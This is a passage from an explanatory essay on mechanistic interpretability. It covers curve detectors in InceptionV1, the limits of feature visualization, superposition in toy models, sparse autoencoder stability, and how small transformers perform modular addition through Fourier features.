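Olah and colleagues chose examples they found illustrative. After thousands of hours of work, they were persuaded that most neurons are understandable, but a reader cannot check that impression from a few good cases. The work is also slow, and the team spent months on ten curve neurons that they had expected to take a week. *Curve Detectors* says that the basic function of a neuron family is usually clear at a glance and that only a complete account takes so long. But the quick version relies almost entirely on feature visualization and dataset examples, so the reliability of those methods matters a great deal.

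In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) tested neurons chosen at random. They showed people some images that strongly excite a neuron and some that weakly excite it, then asked which of two new photographs would excite it more. Over 1,900 participants gave more than 130,000 answers about 767 neurons in nine networks, which ranged from InceptionV1 to models with 89 million parameters.

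With real photographs as the explanation, people were right about 80% of the time on the easiest version of the task, in which the two new photographs came from the extremes of the neuron's range. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy fell sharply when the photographs were less extreme. Feature visualizations helped less than real photographs did for every network, and none of the networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. The study tested whether people can predict what excites a neuron. It did not ask them to explain any weights, which requires labels for the neurons at both ends of a weight and is presumably harder.

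Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that feature visualizations can mislead completely. They added a small circuit to InceptionV1 whose output is equivalent to

a = ReLU(d − k·e) + ReLU(f − k·(1 − e))

Here d is the activation of a neuron for doughnuts, f is the activation of a neuron for feathers, and k is a very large number. The value e comes from a classifier that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for the artificial images that feature visualization produces. On a photograph the first term is zero and a equals f, so the new neuron detects feathers. During feature visualization the second term is zero, so the picture shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues did this to the whole last layer, which scrambled all its visualizations but only lowered the network's accuracy from 69.1% to 68.7%.

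Geirhos and colleagues found a related problem in the InceptionV1 that Olah's team studied, which nobody had tampered with. They generated images for neurons in the last layer, where each neuron stands for a known class, and compared how the network processed them with how it processed photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the activations for a generated image of a cat were about as similar to those for photographs of cats as the activations for a photograph of an unrelated class were.

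They also proved that, for most kinds of function, knowing which inputs produce the highest and lowest values is not enough to predict the value at any other input. They recommend using feature visualization to form hypotheses but not to confirm them.

This weakens some claims about InceptionV1 more than others. The curve neurons are only a few layers from the pixels, and the evidence for them also includes drawn curves, hand-labelled photographs and the weights. In many of the diagrams in *Visualizing Weights*, each neuron's only label is a generated picture, so a misleading picture would lead readers to misinterpret the weight.

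### From ten curve neurons to one circle

Later research has questioned whether the neuron is the right thing to label. The ten curve detectors leave gaps at some orientations. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, looked for the missing detectors with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large set. Some of these directions were curve detectors that filled gaps. Others were separate parts of neurons that respond to several things.

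Fel, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Structuring Sparsity*, argue that the new detectors are also fragments. Their method looks for small groups of directions instead of single ones, and one such group stayed active for curves at every orientation. As a curve turns through 360 degrees, the group's activations trace a closed loop. Fel and colleagues split this loop into simple waves:

- A wave that repeats once per full turn accounts for 59% of the variance and encodes the curve's direction.
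- One that repeats twice accounts for 18% and is the same for a curve and its upside-down version.
- One that repeats three times accounts for 12%.

A neuron can respond to a narrow range of orientations by adding such waves together. For example, cos θ falls to 0 at 90 degrees from its peak, whereas cos θ + cos 2θ + cos 3θ falls to 0 at 45 degrees. On this account, the ten neurons compute different weighted sums of one circular representation. This also explains why some curve neurons in earlier layers respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way, since their input comes mainly from the wave that repeats twice. The earlier labels still correctly describe what excites each neuron, but they split a single representation into ten parts.

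Other recent work studies vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and process them much as language models process tokens. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes curve detectors in these networks, tested with drawn curves at different angles, and features that respond mainly to a patch's position in the image. Olah and colleagues had already found curve detectors in four families of convolutional networks, so finding them in a very different architecture makes it less likely that they are peculiar to InceptionV1.

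*Seeing Through Circuits* (2026) identifies the connections between components that a vision transformer needs to recognise a single class. It argues for studying connections because a list of neurons describes which information the network encodes but not how that information moves through the network.

*"World Knowledge" in the Weights* (2026) is the closest in aim to the InceptionV1 work. It builds a graph of concepts from weights that stay the same for every image. These weights come from cross-layer transcoders, networks trained to imitate the original's layers using features that are rarely active, so the graph represents the original network only as accurately as the transcoders imitate it.

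### A car feature inside dog neurons

The car neuron in mixed4c appears to have one clear meaning. Olah and colleagues found that, in the next layer, the network spreads the car feature over several neurons that mainly detect dogs, instead of passing it through a large weight to another car neuron.

Someone who labels those neurons "dog" and then reads the positive weights from the car neuron would wrongly conclude that the network treats cars as evidence of dogs, even though the weights are large and both labels fit the images that activate the neurons most. Olah and colleagues suggest that the network saves neurons this way, and that it can still tell cars and dogs apart later as long as they rarely appear together.

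Another InceptionV1 neuron responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and changing it changes them all.

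## Five features in two neurons: why one weight has no single meaning

A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things, like the InceptionV1 neuron that responds to both cats and the fronts of cars. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. This is hard to check in InceptionV1 because nobody has a full list of its features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) therefore trained very small networks on artificial data, where they could choose the features themselves.

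### Squeezing features into fewer dimensions

The input x is a list of features. Each feature is zero with a probability S, called its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A matrix W compresses the list into a shorter list h, and the transpose of W expands it again:

h = Wx

output = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The network is trained to reproduce its input. For each feature, the error is the squared difference between output and input, multiplied by an importance value that the researchers set.

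Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the hidden space. If two columns are at right angles, their features don't affect each other. Otherwise, when one feature is active, it changes the sum for the other. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

The network received five features of different importance and had two hidden dimensions. When no feature was ever zero, the network kept the two most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

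The ReLU makes this possible. Elhage and colleagues explain that without it, storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile, because the interference outweighs the benefit of the extra features.

### The pentagon by hand

Suppose that every feature is either 0 or 1, and that the five directions are 72 degrees apart. The cosine of the angle is 0.309 between neighbours and −0.809 between features two steps apart. Let L be the squared length of each column. A single active feature should come back as 1, and its neighbours should stay at 0:

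L + b = 1

0.309L + b = 0

The solution is L = 1.447 and b = −0.447. The two more distant features receive −0.809 × 1.447 − 0.447 = −1.618, which ReLU replaces with zero. The network can therefore recover any single active feature perfectly from two dimensions, but not pairs of active features.

| Active features | Sums before ReLU, features 1 to 5 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, −1.618, −1.618, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
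| 1 and 2 | 1.447, 1.447, −1.171, −2.789, −1.171 | 1.447, 1.447, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 | −0.171, 0.447, −0.171, −1.171, −1.171 | 0, 0.447, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active together, both come back too strong. When features 1 and 3 are active together, both vanish from the output, and feature 2, which was not in the input, appears at 0.447. This happens because directions 1 and 3 add up to 0.618 times direction 2. The hidden layer is therefore in the same state as if feature 2 alone were active at 0.618, and no later layer can tell the two cases apart.

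The pentagon works better than giving two features their own dimensions and outputting a constant for the other three, but only when features rarely occur together. If each feature is present 5% of the time, independently of the others, the pentagon's expected squared error is 0.030, compared with 0.143 for the alternative. If each feature is present half the time, the pentagon's error is 1.51, compared with 0.75.

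The pentagons that Elhage and colleagues trained also had negative biases and columns slightly longer than 1. But their features could take any value up to 1, and a bias as low as −0.447 would set the output to zero for every feature weaker than 0.309, so the best compromise is a little different.

### Trying to label one weight

With feature 1 pointing along the first axis, these are the ten entries of W:

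| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden number | 1.203 | 0.372 | −0.973 | −0.973 | 0.372 |
| Second hidden number | 0 | 1.144 | 0.707 | −0.707 | −1.144 |

We could describe the 0.372 under feature 2 as slightly raising the first hidden number, but that hidden number has no meaning of its own, since three features raise it and two lower it.

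We can't find a simple label for the weight by removing it either. If we set it to zero, feature 2 comes back as 0.86 instead of 1, and feature 3 falsely appears at 0.36. When feature 3 alone is active, feature 2 falsely appears at 0.36. So this weight, which seemed to be about feature 2, also kept each of the two features from appearing when only the other was active. It could do this only together with the −0.973 under feature 3.

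We can also turn the whole pentagon by 18 degrees. All ten entries change, and the 0.372 becomes 0, but WᵀW stays the same and so does the output for every input. The output depends on the angles between the columns, which no single entry can specify.

Elhage and colleagues normally use the word "neuron" only for units with a nonlinearity. A nonlinearity would rule out such rotations, so they repeated the experiment with a ReLU on the hidden layer. Features then tended to line up with neurons. When the features were dense, many neurons represented just one feature each, and their weights were easy to interpret. As the features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, representing more than one feature.

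Networks can compute with features in superposition as well as store them that way. Elhage and colleagues trained 40 neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, as in the comparing network for exclusive-or, so 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network represented more features than it had neurons. Many of its neurons had a large weight for one main feature and smaller weights for others, so their strongest activations came almost entirely from the main feature, while weaker ones came from a mix of features. In InceptionV1, the curve neuron that Cammarata labelled by hand may be an example, and the car feature spread over dog neurons is a more likely one.

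### Superposition in large models

Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks, but were much less sure that the neat geometry would. Large models have room for superposition. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can all be exactly at right angles to each other, but the number that can be almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/64, compared with 0.309 or −0.809 in the pentagon. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of features can be exponential in the number of neurons even if each feature must be readable by a linear function.

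In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025), Liu, Liu and Gore looked for superposition in four families of open language models with roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row of the unembedding matrix as its direction. All four families represented far more tokens than they had dimensions, and the average squared overlap between directions fell roughly in inverse proportion to the model's width.

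They argue that this partly explains why larger models predict text better. In their toy model, strong superposition makes the error fall as 1/m for a wide range of feature frequencies. They fitted the language models' errors to a power of 1/m and found an exponent of 0.91, close to the predicted 1.

The evidence about the unembedding is solid but limited. The directions of 50,000 tokens must overlap in a space of a few thousand dimensions, and random directions would also have an average squared overlap of 1/m. The more interesting features are in the middle layers, where nobody can simply count them. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a new version of a 2024 study of the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, says the toy models showed that superposition definitely occurs in at least some situations.

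### Are features directions?

Superposition assumes that features are directions, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the claim that each feature lies along a one-dimensional line and that an activation vector is a sum of a few such features. Only the step from features to activations has to be linear. The features themselves can be nonlinear functions of the input. For example, whether a photograph contains a car is a very nonlinear function of its pixels.

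Elhage and colleagues give several reasons to expect this. A neuron that matches its input against a pattern of weights produces a larger output when the match is better. Also, if a feature is a direction, a neuron in the next layer can pick it out in one step, because the neuron can compute only a weighted sum before its nonlinearity.

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects a lot of supporting evidence. Researchers have found directions for sentiment, the latitude and longitude of places, and the Golden Gate Bridge. Strengthening the Golden Gate Bridge direction in Claude 3 Sonnet steered its answers towards the bridge, which is better evidence than a probe alone.

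The result can depend on which feature is tested. One experiment in the survey used linear probes to read the board from a model trained on Othello moves. The probes were only 62–75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but 99% accurate at telling the current player's pieces from the opponent's. A researcher who tried only the black and white labels would have counted this model as evidence against the hypothesis.

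The days of the week are a more serious counterexample. Engels and colleagues found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange them in a circle, in calendar order, and found similar circles for months. A circle takes two coordinates, which we cannot treat as separate features because they are neither independent nor active at different times. When Engels and colleagues changed a model's position on the circle, its answers to questions such as what day comes two days after Monday changed too. They still call the circle linear in the sense that it lies in a flat plane, and propose that activations are sums of low-dimensional features, not only one-dimensional ones.

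They also reported that the weekday circle represents time continuously, with "early" and "late" shifting a day towards its neighbours. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim disagree in *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026). In Llama 3.1 8B, stating a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, although neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Unrelated phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as much. Pushing a day halfway towards the next one hardly changed the hour the model predicted for an event. They conclude that the circle behaves like seven separate states.

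The seven days of the week, laid out in a plane with one active at a time, look somewhat like the pentagon with two more corners, so they could be seven one-dimensional features in superposition. But the toy model does not explain why the days are in calendar order, so the relation between them seems to be part of the representation.

Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis, that all features are directions, from a weak one, that some are. Counterexamples such as circular features can refute the strong version, and *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it almost certainly false for transformer language models. The weak version is well supported, but it doesn't guarantee that a given feature in a given model is a direction.

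### Recovering the features from activations

If activations are sums of a few features, it should be possible to work backwards and find the features. Sparse autoencoders, which Gorton used on the curve detectors, are the most common attempt. For an activation vector h, a sparse autoencoder computes

f = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

where f has many more entries than h, and σ is a nonlinearity that leaves most of them at zero. Training minimises the difference between h and ĥ. To keep f sparse, some versions add a penalty for active entries, and others, called TopK, keep only the k largest. Each column of W_dec is then a candidate for a feature's direction, and researchers label it by looking at the inputs that activate it.

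This should work well on the pentagon if features rarely occur together, because almost every hidden point then lies on one of five rays, which an autoencoder with five entries can learn. But if features 1 and 3 are both active, the autoencoder will probably represent the resulting point as feature 2 at 0.618, since that takes one feature instead of two.

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so one test is to retrain the autoencoder from different random weights and see whether it finds the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, did this with the same data in the same order. They matched the features of the two runs as well as possible and counted a pair as shared if its cosine similarity was at least 0.7 in both the encoder and the decoder. For autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on a layer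 of Llama 3 8B, only 30% were shared. For a smaller autoencoder on Pythia 160M, 42% were shared, and across nine runs about 35% of features appeared in only one.

Many of the unshared features were meaningful. One run had a clear feature for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while the closest match in the other run responded to fragments of words. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an autoencoder is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model "truly" uses.

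### The defenders' reply

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) reply in *Position* that the right design and training can make the features much more consistent, and they argue that the field should make consistency a priority. They reached a consistency of 0.80 using TopK autoencoders on a language model. They also cite a theorem from the older field of dictionary learning, under which the features are unique up to order and scale if the data are varied enough and exactly sparse, the autoencoder reconstructs the data perfectly, and one further condition holds.

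The 0.80 is the average cosine similarity between paired features, not the share of features that match, so it contradicts the 30% less directly than it seems to. If 60% of the pairs were identical and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would also be 0.80.

Training choices strongly affect how many features reappear across runs, though. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a small model, with three runs at each of three sparsity levels. When each activation could use 64 features, 64% of features reappeared in all three runs. The share was 56% with 128 features and 3% with 256. Longer training helped at the first two levels. The team could also predict fairly well from a single run which features would reappear.

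The features that fail to reappear may matter less than one would expect from their number. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Removing unstable features hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features from different runs also occupied much the same region of the activation space. Each run seems to produce different axes for that region, much as the pentagon's weights can change completely under a rotation.

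*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) offers the most ambitious defence. It proves that if activations are sparse sums of features, and the features occur in rich enough combinations, then any smaller set of features that describes the activations exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many features for one input. The paper's example is someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and invents one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word meaning "without the pavement".

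The theory predicts that larger autoencoders keep the features of smaller ones and add rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into vectors. About 70% of the features in autoencoders of size 4,096 had matches in every larger one, up to size 131,072. Autoencoders trained on different kinds of text shared 26% to 59% of their features.

This is a good reason to take the shared features seriously, but the theorem assumes the linear representation hypothesis, and 30% of the smaller autoencoders' features still had no consistent match. Reappearing also doesn't prove that a model uses a feature. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on transformers with random weights produced features with plausible explanations. For now, features from a single run are candidates, and the most credible are those that reappear and change the output when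 researchers intervene on them.

### From features back to weights

Even a perfect list of features would describe only what the activations represent. Gupta and colleagues mention work showing that a model can represent a cyclic concept as a circle without using the circle in its computation. To explain the computation, we need to know how the weights turn one layer's features into the next layer's.

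A natural way to measure the connection between two features is to multiply the weights along the path between them, as Voss and colleagues did with expanded weights. In the pentagon this gives WᵀW, a table of 25 connections between input and output features. Five of these connect a feature to itself, each with a weight of 1.447. They are the only connections we would expect, because the task is to copy each feature. But the table also contains ten weights of 0.447 and ten of −1.171, which connect unrelated features.

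In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) call these interference weights and suspect that they are the main obstacle to explaining a whole model at once. When they trained two toy networks on the same task, the real connections were positive in both, but the interference weights in one network were unrelated to those in the other. In a harder example with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds of weight overlapped in size, so ignoring small weights would not separate them.

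A principled way to separate them is to remove each connection and check whether the error rises. This is practical in a toy network, but a large model may have tens of millions of known features, and ten million features in each of two layers would give 100 trillion possible connections. Olah and colleagues describe their note as preliminary and are not certain that interference can be ignored. In the pentagon, interference does affect behaviour, because the weights of −1.171 erase features 1 and 3 when they occur together.

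They also give an example with just one weight between two layers. Suppose a network must double each of two features but has only one hidden dimension, so it stores one feature as positive numbers and the other as negative numbers. A single weight of 2 then doubles whichever feature is active. We know exactly what this weight does, but it belongs to two computations at once, which makes it awkward to use methods meant to divide a network's weights into separate parts.

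## A network that does modular addition: weights that make sense in another basis

Turning the pentagon by 18 degrees changed all ten of its weights without changing its output, so how complicated weights look depends partly on the basis. The clearest example is a small transformer that does modular addition. Its weights look like noise in the usual coordinates, but in another basis most of them follow a formula from school trigonometry.

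### A network that learns late

Modular addition wraps around, as on a clock face, where four hours after ten o'clock is two o'clock. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a transformer to add modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It receives two numbers a and b from 0 to 112 and must output the remainder when a + b is divided by 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The transformer has one attention layer with four heads (parallel copies of the attention step, each with its own weights) and an MLP with 512 neurons. Each number is a separate token with its own starting vector of 128 entries, and the input does not encode that 57 is one more than 56.

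Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. After about 1,400 epochs, or passes through the training pairs, the network had memorised them, but its accuracy on the other 70% stayed low until around epoch 10,000, when it climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this kind of delayed learning in 2022 and named it grokking.

### Lists of numbers as waves

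The first entries of all the starting vectors form a list of 113 weights, one for each number from 0 to 112. The usual description of this list states each weight. The Fourier basis describes the same list as a constant plus one cosine wave and one sine wave for each frequency k from 1 to 56. At the number n, these waves have the values cos(2πkn/113) and sin(2πkn/113), so a wave of frequency k goes through k full cycles between 0 and 113. The constant and the 112 waves can reproduce any list of 113 numbers exactly, so the change of basis loses no information.

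A list of five weights shows how this can help:

0.5, −0.405, 0.155, 0.155, −0.405

To find how much of a wave the list contains, we multiply each entry in the list by the matching entry in the wave, add up the products, and multiply the total by 2/5. The result is 0.5 for the cosine wave of frequency 2, which has the values 1, −0.809, 0.309, 0.309 and −0.809. It is zero for all the other waves, so a single number now describes five weights that had no obvious pattern.

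A wave can be even harder to spot in a longer list. In a list of 113 numbers, the cosine wave of frequency 42 starts 1, −0.69, −0.04, 0.75, −1.00. The wave is regular, but each step covers more than a third of a cycle, so neighbouring values seem unrelated.

### Adding by rotating

Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network uses these waves to turn addition into rotation. For a frequency k, let w = 2πk/113. The algorithm has four steps:

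1. The starting vectors represent a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), and b by cos(wb) and sin(wb). This puts each number at a point on a circle.
2. Attention and the MLP combine the two points using the identities cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. For each possible answer c, the output weights compute cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc), which equals cos(w(a + b − c)).
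4. The network does this for a few frequencies, adds up the results for each c, and picks the answer with the highest total.

The score cos(w(a + b − c)) reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct answer. Wrapping around needs no separate step, because adding 113 to a number moves its point around the circle k full times, back to where it started.

We can add 3 and 4 modulo 5 in this way. With frequency 1, each unit is 72 degrees, so 3 is at 216 degrees, with cosine −0.809 and sine −0.588, and 4 is at 288 degrees, with cosine 0.309 and sine −0.951. The identities give

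cos: (−0.809)(0.309) − (−0.588)(−0.951) = −0.809

sin: (−0.588)(0.309) + (−0.809)(−0.951) = 0.588

This is the point at 144 degrees, where 2 sits. The scores for the five possible answers are:

| Answer c | Frequency 1 | Frequency 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.5 |
| 4 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.5 |

With frequency 1 alone, the right answer scores highest, but by a margin of only 0.69. Adding frequency 2 increases the margin to 2.5. With 113 numbers, the extra frequencies matter much more. At frequency 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. At frequency 35, the same wrong answer scores −0.990, so its total across the two frequencies is far below the correct answer's.

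### The evidence from weights and ablations

When Nanda and colleagues rewrote the starting vectors in the Fourier basis, only six of the 56 frequencies had a significant size. The later parts of the network use five of these: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The size of each frequency combines all 128 coordinates of the starting vectors, so rotating the residual stream would leave it the same even if the rotation changed every weight.

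The output weights are just as regular. The matrix that turns the activations of the 512 neurons into scores for the 113 possible answers has 57,856 entries. Cosine and sine waves at the five key frequencies reproduce it with an error below 0.55% of its size, so ten numbers are enough to describe each neuron's output weights closely, instead of 113. In 433 of the neurons, a single frequency explains more than 85% of the variation in activation, and the output weights of these neurons contain only that frequency.

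Nanda and colleagues then replaced or removed parts of the network and measured its loss, the error that training minimises. Giving all 113 answers equal probability would produce a loss of 4.73.

| Change | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons with formulas at one frequency each | 0.00000025 |
| Replace the scores with a weighted sum of five cosines | 0.00000005 |
| Keep only the ten wave directions the output weights read | 0.00000012 |
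| Remove those ten directions | 5.27 |

Two of these replacements made the network better, which suggests that they removed leftover noise. Removing any one of the five key frequencies from the scores increased the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not increase it. Four more networks with different random starting weights used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks.

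The formula therefore predicts both what the network outputs and which parts of it matter. However, the weighted sum of cosines leaves 5% of the variation in the scores unexplained, and 79 neurons do not fit a single frequency well.

### What changed before the accuracy did

Nanda and colleagues also used the formula to look for the algorithm while the network was still getting most of the new pairs wrong. In one measurement, they kept only the key frequencies in the scores. In the other, they removed those frequencies and checked how well the network still did on its training pairs.

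Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the network's error on both training and test pairs hardly changed. During this time, the key frequencies alone produced increasingly accurate answers, and removing them reduced performance on the training pairs more and more. The network was replacing memorised answers with the general algorithm. Test accuracy jumped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as the network removed the rest of the memorised solution.

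Weight decay, which steadily shrinks all weights during training, seems to cause this, because the general algorithm works with smaller weights than memorisation does. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks did not grok.

*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why different runs settle on different frequencies. It proves that in simplified two-layer networks, frequencies compete within each neuron. The frequency that starts out largest and has the best-aligned input and output waves comes to dominate, so the random starting weights determine which one it is.

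### Clock or pizza

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) use the name "clock" for the algorithm described by Nanda and colleagues. They found that similar networks can also add using a different algorithm, which they call the "pizza".

The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between two points on the circle instead of adding their angles. In the example above, the midpoint of 3 (at 216 degrees) and 4 (at 288 degrees) is at 252 degrees, 0.81 from the centre. Doubling that angle gives 504 degrees, which is equivalent to 144, the position of 2. For 1 + 1, which also equals 2, the midpoint is at 72 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint, and doubling its angle also gives 144. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network has to treat both ends of the line alike. It can do this with absolute values, which ReLU neurons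 compute easily, as in the comparing network for exclusive-or. The clock algorithm has to multiply, and Zhong and colleagues attribute that multiplication to attention.

The pizza's score for an answer is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

where the extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. This gives the pizza a weakness. On an ordinary clock face, 1 and 7 are opposite each other, and so are 2 and 8. Both midpoints lie at the centre, and the network cannot tell the pairs apart at that frequency, although their sums differ.

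Zhong and colleagues trained two transformers to add modulo 59, one ordinary and one with fixed attention. When they isolated one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the resulting scores and the clock formula explained 75%. This network was 32.8% accurate with one circle and 91.4% accurate with three, so it needs several imperfect copies of the algorithm. As they gradually strengthened the attention in other networks, the solutions switched fairly sharply from pizza to clock.

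They also found networks that fitted neither description. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task had circular starting vectors, while some of the others had lines or more complicated curves. The test for circularity was strict, and a direction that mixed two frequencies would fail it, but the results still show that one successful explanation does not cover every network trained on the task.

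McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the clock and the pizza are two versions of one abstract algorithm. They compare this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13.

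In the network, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less exact way. At frequency 14, numbers that differ by 8 are neighbours on the circle, so the neurons narrow the answer to 50 or a number a few steps of 8 away. At frequency 35, the neighbours differ by 42. Only the correct answer is close at every frequency. McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of frequencies needed to clearly separate the correct answer from the others grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and their trained networks fitted this prediction well.

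This abstraction is useful because it predicts something about networks nobody has examined yet. But it leaves out a difference that matters for finding likely mistakes, which is that only the pizza algorithm handles numbers on opposite sides of the circle poorly. So whether the two are the same algorithm depends on the level of description.

A later paper by much of the same team, *On the geometry and topology of representations* (Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, 2025), disputes the evidence itself. The team examined the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had released and found that the inputs to its neurons at one frequency filled a disc, as the midpoints in the pizza algorithm do. The inputs should have formed a circle if the attention layer had already added the angles. After comparing hundreds of trained networks, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the clock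 "does not occur naturally in practice".

Some details of the original network also support this. Nanda and colleagues found that only two of its four attention heads multiply waves together, one at frequency 35 and one at 52, so the MLP must compute the products for the other three frequencies.

The scores can also be misleading. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) found that the clock formula fitted the scores of a pizza network better than the pizza formula did, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. Most of the neurons carry a second, weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave compensates for the pizza method's weakness when the midpoint is near the centre, which makes the total look like a clock's. The pizza mechanism therefore seems well established, but it is doubtful whether any of these networks runs a pure clock.

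### Grading an explanation by the proof it allows

Without an explanation of how a network works, we can be certain of its accuracy only by running it on every input. An explanation should make some of this work unnecessary. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses this idea to evaluate explanations. It uses an explanation to prove that the network's accuracy is at least some value, then measures how much computation the proof takes and how close the guaranteed value is to the true one. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as testing an explanation's simplicity and accuracy together.

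Gross and colleagues tried it on an easier task than modular addition. Their one-layer transformers, without an MLP, received four numbers from 0 to 63 and had to output the largest. Attention to a number grows by a factor of about 3.4 each time the number goes up by one, so nearly all the attention goes to the largest number, which the network copies to the output. The researchers trained 151 networks and tried 102 kinds of proof.

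| Proof | Approximate operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 141 trillion | 99.9% |
| Split the network into separate paths | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use the whole explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

Splitting the network into paths cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by under five percentage points. Using the whole explanation saves much less additional computation and lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. This is mainly because the explanation treats each matrix as a simple pattern plus a small error, and the proof has to assume that the errors combine in the worst possible way. They mostly don't, but Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short reason why.

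A weak guarantee can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, or only that nobody can prove the noise is harmless. It can still be informative. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied such proofs to networks trained on a more general family of tasks, and many of the networks where the proofs failed did not fit the proposed explanation.

Yip and colleagues used the same standard to criticise the explanations of modular addition. Nanda and colleagues had described the MLP's inputs and outputs, and Zhong and colleagues had checked on every input that it doubles the angle, but neither group explained how its 512 ReLU neurons do this.

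The answer of Yip and colleagues is that the neurons estimate the area under a curve. In a pizza network, each neuron's input weights are a wave shifted by some angle φ, and its output weights are a wave shifted by almost exactly 2φ. The shifts are spread fairly evenly around the circle. With infinitely many neurons, their sum would become an integral over all shifts from −π to π:

∫ ReLU[cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c))

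The right-hand side is the score the algorithm needs. Each real neuron adds one rectangle to the estimate. The formula on the left gives the rectangle's height, and the size of the neuron's weights determines its width. He and colleagues found the same doubled shift in their own networks. They describe the neurons as voting, with errors that cancel because the shifts are evenly spread.

Yip and colleagues measured the error of this estimate at 3% to 5% by running all inputs. Although this is one of the best-understood networks in the field, they could prove from the weights alone only that the error is at most 48% to 70%, depending on the frequency. Any limit below 100% is still informative, and this one takes far less computation than checking every pair. But the limit applies only to the MLP's estimate of the integral, so it doesn't guarantee the accuracy of the whole network.

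### Knowing which basis to try

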